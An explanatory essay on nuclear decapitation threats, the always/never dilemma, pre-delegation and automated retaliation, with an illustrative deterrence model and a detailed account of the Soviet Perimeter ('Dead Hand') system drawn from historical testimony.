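# Decapitation threats and automated or pre-delegated nuclear retaliation

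## What is a decapitation strike, and what must survive for a state to retaliate?

A decapitation strike is an attack that aims to kill a state's leaders, or cut their communications, before they can order retaliation. In the nuclear case, the attacker hopes to escape punishment without finding and destroying every weapon on the other side. Nuclear deterrence rests on a threat to strike back. To carry out that threat, a state needs surviving weapons and someone with authority who can learn of the attack, choose a response and get an order to the crews. The leaders, command posts, sensors and communications needed to do this make up the command system, which specialists usually call NC3 (nuclear command, control and communications). If an attacker disables it, there may be nobody left who can order the launch of undamaged missiles.

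In 1978 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, considered what would happen if a nuclear attack came while the president was in Washington. It found that the president could command the forces until the attack killed him, or could try to escape and survive, "but not both". This finding appears in a once top-secret history that Burr (2012) published in *Declassified Pentagon History Provides Hair-Raising Scenarios of U.S. Vulnerabilities to Nuclear Attack*. Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, concluded that the Pentagon's command centre would not survive a nuclear attack. It also concluded that the airborne post intended as a substitute was vulnerable to electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy from a nuclear explosion that can disable electronics.

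Such an attack might not need many weapons. Steinbruner (1986), in *Managerial Demands of Modern Weapons Systems*, estimated that it would take 1 to 5 per cent of either superpower's arsenal and thought 1 per cent was probably enough. Blair (1985), in *Strategic Command and Control*, argued that strategists had spent twenty-five years on the survival of weapons and too little on the system that would direct them. Blair concluded that the command system's weakness ruled out effective retaliation and invited a Soviet first strike. But according to Davis (2019), in *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, the most credible assessment of the mid-1980s was that devastating retaliation would still follow, though a surprise attack might make it less coherent. Burr also leaves open whether American officials exaggerated what Soviet forces could do. The declassified record shows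 that planners could not rule out decapitation, but it does not settle whether Moscow could have achieved it, and little is known about Soviet targeting plans.

### How a launch order travels

The American chain is the best documented, and *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) follows it from the first warning to the launch crews. Satellites with infrared sensors detect the heat of a missile's engines almost as soon as it lifts off, and ground stations pass the data to command centres in Colorado, Nebraska and the Pentagon. Radars can pick up the missile about ten minutes into its flight. Officers look for agreement between two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, a rule that the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) calls "dual phenomenology". An attacker who blinds the satellites or destroys the radars removes that cross-check. Even with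 both working, the warning may leave doubt. Burr quotes a 1970 Pentagon review panel that thought it possible no president could be sure an attack was in progress until nuclear explosions were confirmed.

Officers then bring the president into an emergency conference over a secure line, give their assessment and set out the options. The president can order a launch without anyone's consent. A missile from Russia takes around 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast takes about half that. Some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service estimate that, after allowing time for detection and launch, the president has less than ten minutes to decide. An attacker can break the chain at this point by killing the president or keeping the president out of the conference.

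A launch order is valid only if the officers who receive it can confirm who gave it. The US president identifies himself with a code on a plastic card, the "biscuit", which does not unlock any weapon. A military aide carries the "football", a briefcase with the strike options and communications equipment. This link can fail without an enemy attack. After Ronald Reagan was shot in 1981, he lost contact with the aide, and his card ended up in a hospital bin with his clothes and had to be retrieved by the FBI.

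The Pentagon's command centre then turns the decision into an Emergency Action Message of about 150 characters, which contains the strike plan, the launch time and the codes that authenticate the order and unlock the weapons. This takes about a minute. If the ground centres are destroyed, two types of aircraft can take over, and one of them, the E-6B, can launch land-based missiles. In 1961 the United States also developed a command rocket, which *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes as a last means of broadcasting launch codes if the leadership could not transmit them. An attacker probably has more ways to disrupt this stage than any other: electromagnetic pulse, jamming, cyber attack, or strikes on satellites and transmitters. A 1981 study for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, which Burr summarises, rated the probability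 of a prompt and assured launch as "low" for bombers, land-based missiles and submarines if early strikes degraded the command system.

The launch crews are the last link in the chain. They compare the codes in the message with codes on a sealed card from a safe. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and any two crews can authorize a launch, so the squadron can still fire after losing three. These missiles can launch within two minutes of the order, while submarines need about fifteen. The chain therefore has ample redundancy at this stage, but the crews cannot launch without a valid message. Strategic Command, which now runs the American nuclear forces, estimates the probability that crews will receive such a message and carry it out. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* notes that the command does not combine this estimate with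 its figure for weapon reliability. The probability that the whole chain would work is therefore unknown.

### Killing leaders and cutting communications

*The Three-Body Problem* (Edelman, 2026) defines a decapitation attack as one that would eliminate the president and the designated successors and also degrade the command system enough to prevent retaliation. The loss of leaders and the damage to the command system can happen separately, and they call for different remedies.

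If an attack kills the president but leaves communications working, the state needs a successor quickly, and its officers must agree on who that is. Under American law, the vice president is first in line, followed by the Speaker of the House, the president pro tempore of the Senate, and then the cabinet. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, doubt that more than a handful of these people would be ready to manage a nuclear war, and a large attack could kill many of them at once. If the president is instead alive in a bunker whose transmitters no longer work, a longer list of successors does not help a missile crew that cannot hear from any of them. The crew needs another communication channel or instructions it already has.

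Killing a leader and cutting communications also require different means. To kill a leader, the attacker has to know where the leader is. To cut communications, it can attack fixed equipment, perhaps only for a few hours and without an explosion. Any attack on the command system, whether by missiles, cyber means or jamming, is a counter-command strike, and decapitation is its most extreme aim. A submarine crew that stops receiving messages may be unable to tell whether the government is dead, the government is alive but cut off, or a receiver has failed. Any arrangement that treats silence as evidence of an attack therefore risks a false trigger, in which a retaliation order goes out or authority passes to somebody else although no decapitation strike has happened.

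### The always/never dilemma

The political scientist Peter Feaver describes the underlying conflict as the always/never dilemma. Nuclear weapons must always fire when the proper authority orders it and never fire otherwise. In *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Feaver (2017) told a Senate committee that the "always" requirement matters as much as the "never" because an enemy that believes a clever first strike would leave the arsenal unusable has a strong reason to strike first and early in a crisis. A system that is too careful about preventing unauthorized use can "fail impotent", meaning that it does not fire when properly ordered to.

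Measures that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons tend to make retaliation harder, and vice versa. A permissive action link, a lock that keeps a warhead inert until someone enters a code, protects against a thief or a rogue officer, but it also leaves the weapon unusable if everyone who has the code is dead. Handing out the codes in advance avoids this but brings back the risk of unauthorized use. Feaver and Geers add a third requirement, civilian control, which rules out some otherwise convenient solutions, such as letting command pass automatically to the next general.

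States strike the balance differently, and Feaver calls the two tendencies assertive and delegative control. Under assertive control, top leaders keep launch authority to themselves, and locks or procedures stop anyone else from launching. If those leaders are gone, the weapons go unused. Under delegative control, leaders share that authority with officers below them, who can still fire after losing contact with the top. Feaver's article *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations* offered a general framework for explaining what shapes such systems in new nuclear states, at a time when reliable data about them were scarce.

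Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, separates the authority to launch from the physical ability to do so. American submarine crews had no general permission to start a nuclear war, but according to Knight-Boyle their ability to launch without contact was not completely removed until 1997, when the Pentagon finished fitting coded controls. Narang also argues that all states give up physical control at some point, because weapons that are ready to fire must be in somebody's hands. Some do so in peacetime, others early in a crisis or only deep into a war, so looking only at a peacetime arsenal can mislead. Steinbruner had already observed that a crisis pushes military organisations from preventing unauthorised use towards making sure that orders get through, and that no one can fully plan or control the shift.

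### Ways to respond to a vulnerable command system

A government that fears losing its command system can protect it, launch before it fails, or arrange for other people or a machine to launch afterwards. These options differ in who or what gives the order and in what information is available at the time.

| Response | Who gives the order | When | On what information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening and mobility | The leader | During the attack or after it | Warning data and damage reports, as far as sensors and links survive |
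| More successors | The next person in line whom officers can reach | After the leader dies or loses contact | The same, plus evidence that those higher in line are gone |
| Launch on warning | The leader | Before the warheads land | Sensor data, with minutes to check it |
| Pre-delegation | A subordinate commander | When the stated conditions arise | What the commander can observe, read against older instructions |
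| Semi-automatic retaliation | A duty officer or crew | After machines have checked the conditions and passed authority on | The machines' result, and whatever the crew can check for itself |
| Automated retaliation | A machine | As soon as its sensors meet the set conditions | Sensor readings, under rules that people fixed beforehand |

Hardening, mobility and extra successors disturb the ordinary chain of command least. They make ride-out retaliation possible, which means absorbing the attack and responding with whatever survives. They are also expensive, and the protection they give is never complete. The Congressional Budget Office put the cost of sustaining and modernising the American command system at $154 billion for 2025 to 2034. Edelman expects an enemy to destroy the well-known fixed alternatives to the Pentagon's command centre, which would leave much depending on aircraft. Feaver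 and Geers warn that if contact with several successors comes and goes, the forces may end up with more than one president.

Launch on warning, which American documents usually call "launch under attack", avoids the problem by ordering retaliation before the command system is destroyed. The leader must therefore act on sensor data before any warhead has landed, and the United States received false warnings several times during the Cold War. No rule obliges a president to launch this way. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War*, the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that American forces could withstand an initial attack. Davis would keep the option only for extreme alerts, arguing that a response to a surprise attack could reasonably wait many hours. Defenders reply that an enemy is easier to deter if it must plan for both prompt and delayed retaliation.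 Davis's advice suits a state with submarines at sea and several airborne command posts better than one with a few known bunkers.

Pre-delegation gives commanders authority in advance to use nuclear weapons if the leader cannot give the order. President Eisenhower's instructions of the late 1950s allowed certain commanders to do so when "the urgency of time and circumstances" ruled out a decision by the president. Feaver and Geers see advantages in this approach. It costs almost nothing, the president can make the conditions as strict as he likes, and the chain of command remains legal because the instructions stand in for the order he would presumably have given. The drawback is that a commander who must be able to act without the president needs everything that makes an order look genuine, so an unauthorised order would look genuine too.

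Pre-delegation leaves the decision with political leaders but makes them decide early. In Britain, the plainest example, a new prime minister writes four identical letters telling the submarine commanders what to do if an attack kills both the prime minister and a designated deputy, according to The War Zone's *Letters Of Last Resort Are Post-Apocalyptic Orders for UK Vanguard Sub Crews*. The prime minister thus decides whether to retaliate, perhaps years beforehand and without knowing who will attack or why, while the commander judges whether the attack has happened. Arms Control Wonk (2007) reports that one of the last checks is whether the BBC's morning radio news has gone silent for several days.

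Decisions about retaliation made in advance can be bad ones. Under American standing orders codenamed "Furtherance", if the president died or disappeared during an attack, the United States was to launch a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, regardless of which was responsible. The documents describe this response as automatic, although officers, not machines, would have carried it out. In October 1968, all the advisers at a meeting with President Johnson recommended changing the orders, and he did.

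In semi-automatic retaliation, machines do part of the commander's job, which is to establish whether the conditions for retaliation hold. The best-known example is the Soviet system Perimeter. In a fully automatic system, machines do the rest of the job too, although people still choose the sensors, thresholds and targets and decide when to switch the system on. Feaver told the Senate that the technology to remove people from the launch sequence had existed for decades, and that every generation of leaders had thought using it "foolhardy in the extreme". A person in the chain may panic or disobey, but may also notice that the facts do not fit the instructions, whereas a machine can check only for mistakes that its designers foresaw.

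## Why would a threat to leaders make a state loosen control of its weapons?

Leaders who expect to die before they can order retaliation have a reason to let somebody else order it. John Steinbruner examined the threat in "Nuclear Decapitation", an article in *Foreign Policy* in the winter of 1981–82, and returned to it in 1986. Bruce Blair, Paul Bracken and Peter Feaver worked on the same problem. Taken together, their writings support an argument with six premises:

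1. A state deters nuclear attack by threatening to retaliate, and it can retaliate only if someone can give a valid order.
2. An enemy could kill or cut off the people who give that order, or the state's leaders believe that it could.
3. If nobody else can give the order, such a strike would prevent retaliation, and an enemy that knows this has more reason to attack.
4. The state cannot protect its leaders and communications well enough, at a price it can pay, to remove the fear.
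5. It can restore the threat by letting subordinates or a machine order retaliation once the leaders are gone.
6. Its leaders think the extra deterrence is worth the added risk of an unauthorised or mistaken launch.

Conclusion: the more a state fears decapitation, the more widely, or the earlier in a crisis, it will give others the power to launch.

Blair (2014), in *MAD Fiction*, wrote that each superpower could easily have decapitated the other and that both kept this weakness a closely guarded secret. Bracken (2019), in *NC3 in a Multipolar Nuclear World*, explains that if one blow could kill the president and every legal successor, an enemy might strike to exploit the resulting gap in command. Pre-delegation filled that gap and settled who would be in charge, so that scattered units with working radios did not each become a separate launch authority. Feaver and Geers doubt that any state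 could afford communications that withstand every worst case, even if engineers could build them.

States may also have to loosen control to protect the weapons themselves. A state can scatter its missiles so that an enemy cannot destroy them all. But Press (2019), in *NC3 and Crisis Instability*, points out that if only the leaders can launch them, the enemy need only attack the leaders. Scattering the missiles therefore works only if the state also spreads the ability to launch them.

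Leaders who fear decapitation can give the power to launch to different people or systems. American presidents gave conditional authority to generals and admirals. Soviet leaders, according to Blair, found that idea abhorrent and turned to deep bunkers, a "dead hand" and launch on warning. Some states hand over the ability to launch only when a crisis begins, which Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, calls "conditional control". This suits leaders who fear an attack, because they can keep tight control in peacetime and loosen it when danger rises.

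### How each side's preparations frighten the other

When armed forces shift in a crisis from preventing unauthorised launches to getting orders through, their purpose is defensive. Steinbruner argued that an enemy could otherwise defeat them by destroying their central command. But the enemy can see much of this shift, including missiles leaving their bases and emergency communications coming on the air. Press warns that these steps, which a state may take only to protect itself, resemble preparations to fire and could trigger a pre-emptive strike. The enemy raises its own readiness in response, which gives the first state's leaders more reason to think that an attack on them is near and to hand over more authority. Bracken likewise expects the delegation of launch authority to depend on what the other side is preparing.

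Governments cannot easily loosen control in secret. During the 1973 war in the Middle East, American officials ordered an alert purely as a diplomatic signal and expected to keep it from the public. Steinbruner observes that no one can put American forces on alert without the public finding out.

*Communication Disruption Attacks on NC3* (Bracken, 2020) describes a communications failure on 11 September 2001. The Pentagon wanted to raise its alert level while an unrelated exercise had live nuclear warheads out at Barksdale Air Force Base, where the president's aircraft was about to land and refuel. Vladimir Putin asked for reassurance about the alert, but the White House could not reach the president to answer him. This happened even though US-Russian relations were good that day, and the attackers had no nuclear weapons and were not trying to disrupt communications.

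None of these episodes ended in a spiral, and they are weak evidence that one would occur. Steinbruner himself thought the crises of 1962 and 1973 offered little evidence about later conditions, because in 1962 neither superpower had a fully developed command system and in 1973 only one side was in a nuclear crisis. He thought both governments understood how badly they needed to avoid war, but he worried they also understood that if war looked unavoidable, the side that struck first might keep its command system intact.

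### A simple model of a backup

A small calculation shows how much a backup might add to deterrence. Its numbers are all illustrative, since nobody has measured them. The physicist Ashton Carter also used an assumed number in *The Command and Control of Nuclear War* (1985). He modelled a limited nuclear exchange as eight steps and arbitrarily gave each a 10 per cent chance of going wrong, which left only a 43 per cent chance that the war would go as planned.

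If an enemy strike stops all launch orders with probability *d*, the state retaliates with probability 1 − *d*. The state could add a backup, such as a machine or a general with sealed instructions, that works with probability *b* when the orders have failed. The attacker then escapes retaliation only if the strike stops the orders and the backup also fails, so the probability of retaliation rises to 1 − *d*(1 − *b*).

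| Case | *d* | *b* | Retaliation follows | Attacker escapes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backup | 0.6 | 0 | 40% | 60% |
| Reliable backup | 0.6 | 0.9 | 94% | 6% |
| Backup that the same strike often disables | 0.6 | 0.5 | 70% | 30% |
| Better communications, no backup | 0.3 | 0 | 70% | 30% |
| Better communications and a reliable backup | 0.3 | 0.9 | 97% | 3% |

With *d* at 0.6, a reliable backup cuts the attacker's chance of escaping retaliation from 60% to 6%. To do as well by improving communications alone, the state would have to lower *d* to 0.06, which helps to explain why a cheap backup is tempting. But the backup adds less when communications are better. It raises the chance of retaliation by 54 percentage points when *d* is 0.6 and by 27 when *d* is 0.3.

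The value of *b* is also easy to overestimate. It is the chance that the backup works after a strike has silenced the leadership, and a strike that violent may well have damaged the backup's sensors and radios.

### What the backup costs

Suppose the backup lowers the yearly chance of attack from 0.5 per cent to 0.1 per cent but adds a yearly chance, *m*, of a mistaken launch. If an attack and a mistaken launch are equally bad, the backup is worth having only if *m* is below 0.4 per cent. If a mistaken launch is twice as bad, *m* must be below 0.2 per cent.

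A backup at the 0.4 per cent limit would have nearly an 8 per cent chance of launching by mistake over twenty years, yet its owner would be no less safe than without it. The limit is this high only because the owner thinks an attack is so likely. If the true chance of attack is ten times smaller, and the backup cuts it from 0.05 per cent to 0.01 per cent, the limit drops to 0.04 per cent. A government that exaggerates the threat will therefore accept a backup that makes it less safe.

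Leaders may not know *m* either. In 1961 the American military assured the new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, that the nuclear forces were reliable, safe and secure. McNamara sent a junior assistant, Adam Yarmolinsky, to check. According to Bracken, Yarmolinsky found grossly inadequate use of the locks on warheads and widespread violations of the rule that two people must be present.

A state can reduce the risk of mistaken launch by switching the backup on only in crises. If crises take up 5 per cent of the time, or about eighteen days a year, and account for four-fifths of the backup's benefit, the state keeps 0.32 per cent a year of the full 0.4 per cent. A backup that ran constantly and added 0.5 per cent a year to the risk of mistaken launch would not be worth having. If it ran only in crises, at the same daily risk, it would add only 0.025 per cent. It would remain worth having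 until a crisis day became about thirteen times as dangerous as an ordinary one.

Arceneaux gives reasons to doubt that the margin is as wide as thirteen times. A state that loosens control early in a crisis does so just when uncertainty is spreading and misperception is most likely. Political leaders lose some of their oversight when they most need it, and the enemy may read the change as a sign of hostile intent. If switching on the backup makes an attack more likely, some of the 0.32 per cent disappears. By waiting for a crisis, the state also gives up its cover against a surprise attack in quiet times.

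The threatening state shares this risk, because a mistaken launch would send warheads towards it. Without the backup, its government attacks with a yearly probability of 0.5 per cent and suffers retaliation 40 per cent of the time, so the yearly chance that nuclear weapons hit its cities is 0.2 per cent. With the backup, the probability of attack falls to 0.1 per cent and the chance of retaliation rises to 94 per cent, which gives 0.094 per cent plus *m*, the yearly chance of a mistaken launch. Once *m* passes about 0.11 per cent, the backup puts the people of the threatening state in more danger than before. The enemy would still consider the backup worthwhile, because it makes the enemy safer, until *m* reaches 0.4 per cent. Planners who threaten another state's leaders should include this added danger when they assess their own policy, and also allow for the fall in their strike's chance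 of escaping retaliation from 60 per cent to 6 per cent.

### Would an attacker be tempted?

In the model, retaliation either happens or does not, but American planners in the Cold War mostly feared that it would be only partial. Bracken writes that a Soviet attack on communications would have aimed to make the American response "ragged" and less devastating, not to prevent it altogether. If a ragged response would still destroy dozens of cities, an attacker gains little by reducing it. Even a 40 per cent chance of retaliation might deter any government that was not desperate, leaving the backup hardly any attacks to prevent.

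An attacker that hopes to fight a limited war has another reason to spare the other side's leaders, because it needs someone who can order a ceasefire. Carter asked who would be available to help end the war if the United States had killed the Soviet leadership.

Blair, however, argues that the people who ran the nuclear forces did not share the public's confidence in retaliation. In Blair's account, they doubted every way of retaliating after a decapitation strike, and these doubts accumulated until both sides preferred to strike first in a crisis, while their leaders and communications were still intact. If Blair is right, fear of decapitation was strong enough to drive policy whether or not such a strike would have worked. But it would have pushed states towards pre-emption at least as much as towards backup arrangements for retaliation, and a state that plans to strike first has less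 need to arrange for a strike after its leaders are dead.

### Other ways to respond to the same fear

A rich state can buy sturdier communications. From 1961 the US Air Force kept at least one command post, with a general on board, in the air at all times. Carter thought that no component could be invulnerable but that money could make disruption slow, costly and uncertain for the attacker. In the 1980s the United States spent heavily on hardening its communications, and Bracken lists pre-delegation among the procedures that the government clarified in the same period. The Americans treated the two remedies as complements rather than alternatives. In the model, using both makes sense for a state that wants the last few percentage points or does not trust its estimate of *d*.

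Launch on warning is another way to deal with the threat, but it works only if leaders have time to order it. Blair cites a flight time of six minutes for missiles from Soviet submarines near the American coast, which may be too short for officers even to reach the president. The policy also removes some of the human judgment that leaders keep by refusing to delegate. In a passage in Arms Control Wonk's *Blair on Hair Trigger Alert* (2007), Blair calls much of the decision process "quasi-automatic" and describes it as going to war by checklist. Blair was a former missile launch officer and a persistent critic of the policy, so this description is not neutral. A summary of Blair (1993), in *The logic of accidental nuclear war*, lists both launch on warning and a readiness to delegate as features of the same vulnerable systems, so a state that adopts one has not necessarily rejected the other.

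Rulers who fear their own generals are a harder case for the argument, because they may think a coup more likely than a foreign strike and so refuse to give officers the means to launch. According to Arceneaux, states that delegate only late in a crisis typically do so because they distrust the military, and they accept that they may be unable to respond to a first strike. Democratic leaders can have the same fear. When French generals rebelled in Algeria in 1961, President de Gaulle ordered the early detonation of a nuclear device at the Sahara test site, which Bracken says kept the bomb out of the plotters' hands.

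A ruler who fears a coup might automate retaliation instead of pre-delegating it to officers, because a machine cannot join a conspiracy, although the technicians who maintain it can. Fear of a coup may therefore lead a ruler either to keep control and accept the risk of decapitation, or to automate. Blair's contrast between American and Soviet choices fits the second possibility, but one contrast between two very different states cannot establish it.

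Leaders may also loosen control, or leave it loose, for reasons unrelated to decapitation. Feaver and Geers find the case for pre-delegation much stronger for defensive weapons, such as nuclear-armed air-defence missiles, because crews have so little time to use them. That problem would exist even if the president were safe. Domestic politics can matter too. President Kennedy's advisers feared that Eisenhower's arrangements would lead to an unauthorised launch and recommended ending them. According to Blair, Kennedy worried about his standing with the Defense Department and neither renewed the letters of authority nor revoked them. General Thomas Power, who commanded the strategic bombers and missiles during the Cuban crisis, had no doubt that he could send the launch order if he lost contact with the president. Nobody in this episode weighed added deterrence against added risk, as the sixth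 premise requires.

### The puzzle of a secret backup

A backup deters an enemy only if the enemy believes it exists. If the enemy does not know about it, the yearly chance of attack stays at 0.5 per cent, and the backup only adds the risk of a mistaken launch. In Stanley Kubrick's satire *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine but puts off announcing it until it is too late. Yet governments have kept such arrangements secret. Feaver and Geers note that presidential delegations of authority are supposed to appear in the *Federal Register*, the US government's official journal, but that the nuclear ones never did.

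Partial secrecy is easier to explain. Feaver and Geers say that some disclosure about pre-delegation helps deterrence, but too much helps an enemy work out how to defeat it. A government might therefore let its enemy know that killing the leaders will not prevent retaliation, but hide who holds the authority and how they would receive instructions. General Power's statement to Congress that he had "conditional authority" to use nuclear weapons had roughly this effect, whatever he intended.

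Complete secrecy needs a different explanation, usually that a backup can reassure its owner. Suppose a leader receives a warning that may be false. If she waits and the attack is real, the attacker has a 60 per cent chance of escaping retaliation. A backup cuts that chance to 6 per cent, so she risks much less by waiting to see whether anything explodes. This works even if the enemy does not know about the backup. A secret backup is worth having if it prevents more hasty launches on false warnings than it causes by its own mistakes, and in that case the enemy also benefits, without knowing it.

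The nearest support for the idea that a backup lets leaders wait is Blair's account of how doubts about retaliation made both superpowers readier to strike first. Greater confidence in retaliation should therefore make a state less ready to do so. But Blair includes pre-delegation and "doomsday machinery" among the methods that insiders doubted, so a backup would calm only leaders who believed in it, and it might also make them bolder in a crisis. A state can also gain the same reassurance without letting anyone else launch. Winnefeld (2019) argues for an option to delay the response because it would make everyone safer, and sturdy communications would let a leader wait by preserving the ability to order retaliation later.

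### What one would expect to observe

A state may loosen control of its weapons for several reasons, so finding loosened control in a state whose leaders are threatened is only weak evidence that the threat caused it. The order of events, the reasons planners recorded and the differences between states are better evidence.

| Where to look | If fear of decapitation loosens control | If other causes matter more |
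|---|---|---|
| Timing | Leaders loosen control soon after an enemy gains new means of killing them or cutting them off | They loosen it before the threat appears, or the threat grows and nothing changes |
| Planning documents | Officials discuss the loss of leaders and communications | Officials discuss the speed of air defence, rivalry between services or cost |
| Differences between states | States with short warning times and few command posts loosen control most | Looseness follows trust in the military, whatever the foreign threat |
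| Behaviour in crises | Leaders hand over authority or switch on a backup as danger rises | Leaders keep their grip or tighten it |
| After the threat recedes | Leaders take authority back once communications improve or relations thaw | The arrangements stay because nobody wants to fight over them |
| Publicity | Leaders let the enemy know that a backup exists, or records show that they valued it as reassurance | They hide it, and records show some other purpose |

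Some of these signs are weaker than they look. A state may keep a backup secret for decades, so its absence from the public record is poor evidence that the state never built one. Planners who want money for a new system have a motive to write about decapitation even if they do not much fear it.

A state that fears decapitation may build bunkers or adopt launch on warning, but only the transfer of launch authority to subordinates or machines supports the argument that such threats lead states to loosen control. The strongest evidence against it would be a state that knew for decades that an enemy could destroy its command system, had the means to create a backup, and still left the launch decision with its leaders alone.

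## What did the Soviet Union build, and how automatic was it?

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, which Western writers often call Dead Hand, to order nuclear retaliation if an attack destroyed its leadership. Most of the evidence suggests that it was semi-automatic, with machines to detect nuclear explosions and lost communications, and officers in a deep bunker to carry out the launch. Some Western writers describe it as a doomsday machine that would launch by itself, and former Soviet officials disagree about whether a fully automatic version also existed.

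### From activation to launch

Perimeter's designers meant it to lie "semi-dormant" until a high official switched it on in a crisis, according to a *Wired* article by Thompson (2009), quoted in Isegoria's *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009). Soviet missiles could not have obeyed a launch order in peacetime anyway, because the leaders first had to issue a "preliminary command" to connect the channels that would carry the order (Podvig, *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, 2025). This probably required a conference call between the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff (the highest military command). Podvig does not think the bar for issuing the preliminary command was prohibitively high, because the command itself did not launch anything.

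The leaders could take this step before any warning of an attack, according to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited. At the same time, they would probably also have authorized the central command post or a reserve one to order retaliation if the leaders no longer could. This second permission was a form of pre-delegation, but machines had to confirm that its conditions held.

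The first condition was that nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory. Perimeter monitored seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors, and some former officials say it also monitored light sensors. A nuclear explosion produces a flash, a burst of radiation and a blast wave that raises the air pressure and shakes the ground. An earthquake only shakes the ground, so a system that waited for several of these signs together would be much less likely to raise a false alarm than one that reacted to any single sign.

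The second condition was loss of contact with the leadership. Podvig writes that the reserve post had to establish that both the political leaders and the General Staff's central command post were gone, so the death of the General Secretary would not have been enough. HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System* reproduces a version of Thompson's sequence in which Perimeter shut down if the line to the General Staff still worked and 15 minutes to an hour passed with no further sign of attack. The designers assumed that someone was then still alive to order retaliation in the normal way. The two conditions give less protection than they seem to, because one accidental explosion near the command posts could both set off the sensors and cut the lines.

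If both conditions held, authority passed to whoever was on duty in the bunker. David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*, as quoted in Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon*, describes several duty officers in *shariki*, hardened concrete globes deep underground. According to the book, these officers "could" launch the command rockets if permission had been given, explosions had been detected and all communications had been lost. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American policy group, summarises Thompson's article as leaving the decision to a single man.

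In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, Blair (1993) writes that the bunker would then send a launch order, including the codes that unlock the missiles, through a buried low-frequency antenna to command rockets up to 600 miles away. These rockets, kept in silos or on mobile launchers, would record the order, launch themselves and broadcast it as they flew over the missile fields. The broadcast would last 20 to 50 minutes, according to the 2001 chapter. Missiles in silos could launch on this signal without any action by their crews, and submarines and bombers could probably receive it too.

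The command rockets had to survive an attack that might destroy other equipment. Korobushin, a general who had been in charge of control systems for the land-based missiles, said that the command rockets' silos could withstand a pressure of 240 kilograms per square centimetre, compared with a little over 100 for ordinary missile silos. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines 1995), a doctoral thesis based on interviews with former Soviet officials, reports his figures.

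### Development and the test of 1984

Accounts of the dates differ, perhaps because some refer to the command rockets and others to the whole system. Hines dates the first design work on the rockets to the mid-1960s and their deployment to the mid-to-late 1970s, citing Vitalii Kataev, an adviser in the Communist Party department that oversaw the defence industry. But in the interview record printed in the same thesis, Kataev says only that the rockets were "definitely operational by the early 1980s". Korobushin mentioned a system developed in 1977 that could order missile launches. Neither man gave a separate date for the bunker and its sensors.

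The system still had problems when Colonel Valery Yarynich, a communications specialist, was assigned to perfect it. West Hawaii Today (2012) describes it as "partially automatic" and reports that it went on combat duty in 1985. *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019) cites the Russian defence ministry's website, which gives the year as 1986.

On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles launched 40 minutes apart, in what looked like an unremarkable test. Russians who had designed and operated the system told Blair more about it, and American officials confirmed key details. The General Staff, working from a simulated war room in Leningrad, had sent an activation message to a special radio station in the Moscow military district. The message contained part of the unlocking code, which the General Staff normally kept from lower commands.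 With that part, the station could order a launch on its own.

The station then sent a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket, a converted SS-20 missile, flew within radio range of SS-18 missiles in Kazakhstan and relayed the order. One SS-18 left its silo and flew to a target area on the Kamchatka peninsula.

The test showed that an order could travel from a radio station through a rocket to a missile in its silo. It is much weaker evidence about what would lead the station to send that order. Blair does not report that sensors detected simulated explosions during the exercise, or that the station worked without its staff. Even in the article that did most to present Perimeter as a doomsday machine, he writes that "a small team" would have to be present in a real war to carry out certain mechanical procedures, and that everything else was automated.

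### Five accounts of the trigger

Four of the five witnesses spoke to Hines, whose interviews also appear in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon. The fifth, Yarynich, was Thompson's main witness. The five held different jobs and did not all mean the same thing by an automatic system.

| Witness | Position | Form of the testimony | Account of the trigger |
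|---|---|---|---|
| Varfolomei Korobushin | Deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which run the land-based missiles | Interview, December 1992, from notes | A fully automatic system exists, but it is off except in a crisis |
| Andriian Danilevich | General Staff adviser on doctrine and strategy | Interview, December 1992, from tape | The Soviet side explored automatic launch and dropped it as too dangerous |
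| Vitalii Kataev | Senior adviser on strategic arms in the Party's Central Committee | Interview, June 1993, from notes | Leaders lift a block in a crisis, and sensors then launch the command rockets |
| Viktor Surikov | Deputy director of the missile industry's main research institute | Interview, September 1993, from notes | He designed the sensor trigger, but the General Staff rejected it |
| Valery Yarynich | Colonel who worked on Perimeter | Conversations with Thompson, published in 2009 | Machines check the conditions and pass authority to people in a bunker |

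Korobushin made the most sweeping claim. He told Hines that the system would launch every remaining missile even if an attack destroyed all the command centres and killed all the leaders, and that nobody needed to push a button. Hines had asked about Presidential Directive 59, an American policy document that suggested early attacks on the Soviet leadership, and Korobushin replied that it "would have been futile". Hines recalls that Korobushin revealed the system rather spontaneously and with anger. Korobushin had some reason to make the system sound as formidable as possible, since he was a general telling a former adversary that its strategy would have failed. When asked whether an earthquake could set the system off, he answered that it was not switched on. That is reassuring about peacetime, but it doesn't address the risk of an accidental launch in a crisis, when the question matters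 most.

Kataev described two ways to launch a command rocket. In the first, the central command gave the order because too little time remained for the normal launch procedure. In the second, which he called Dead Hand, a decision-maker lifted a central block on firing and left the launch to automatic triggers at each command rocket, which responded to light, seismic shock, radiation or a change in air density. Kataev stressed that leaders would lift the block only in extreme danger, expecting to be dead by the time the rockets launched.

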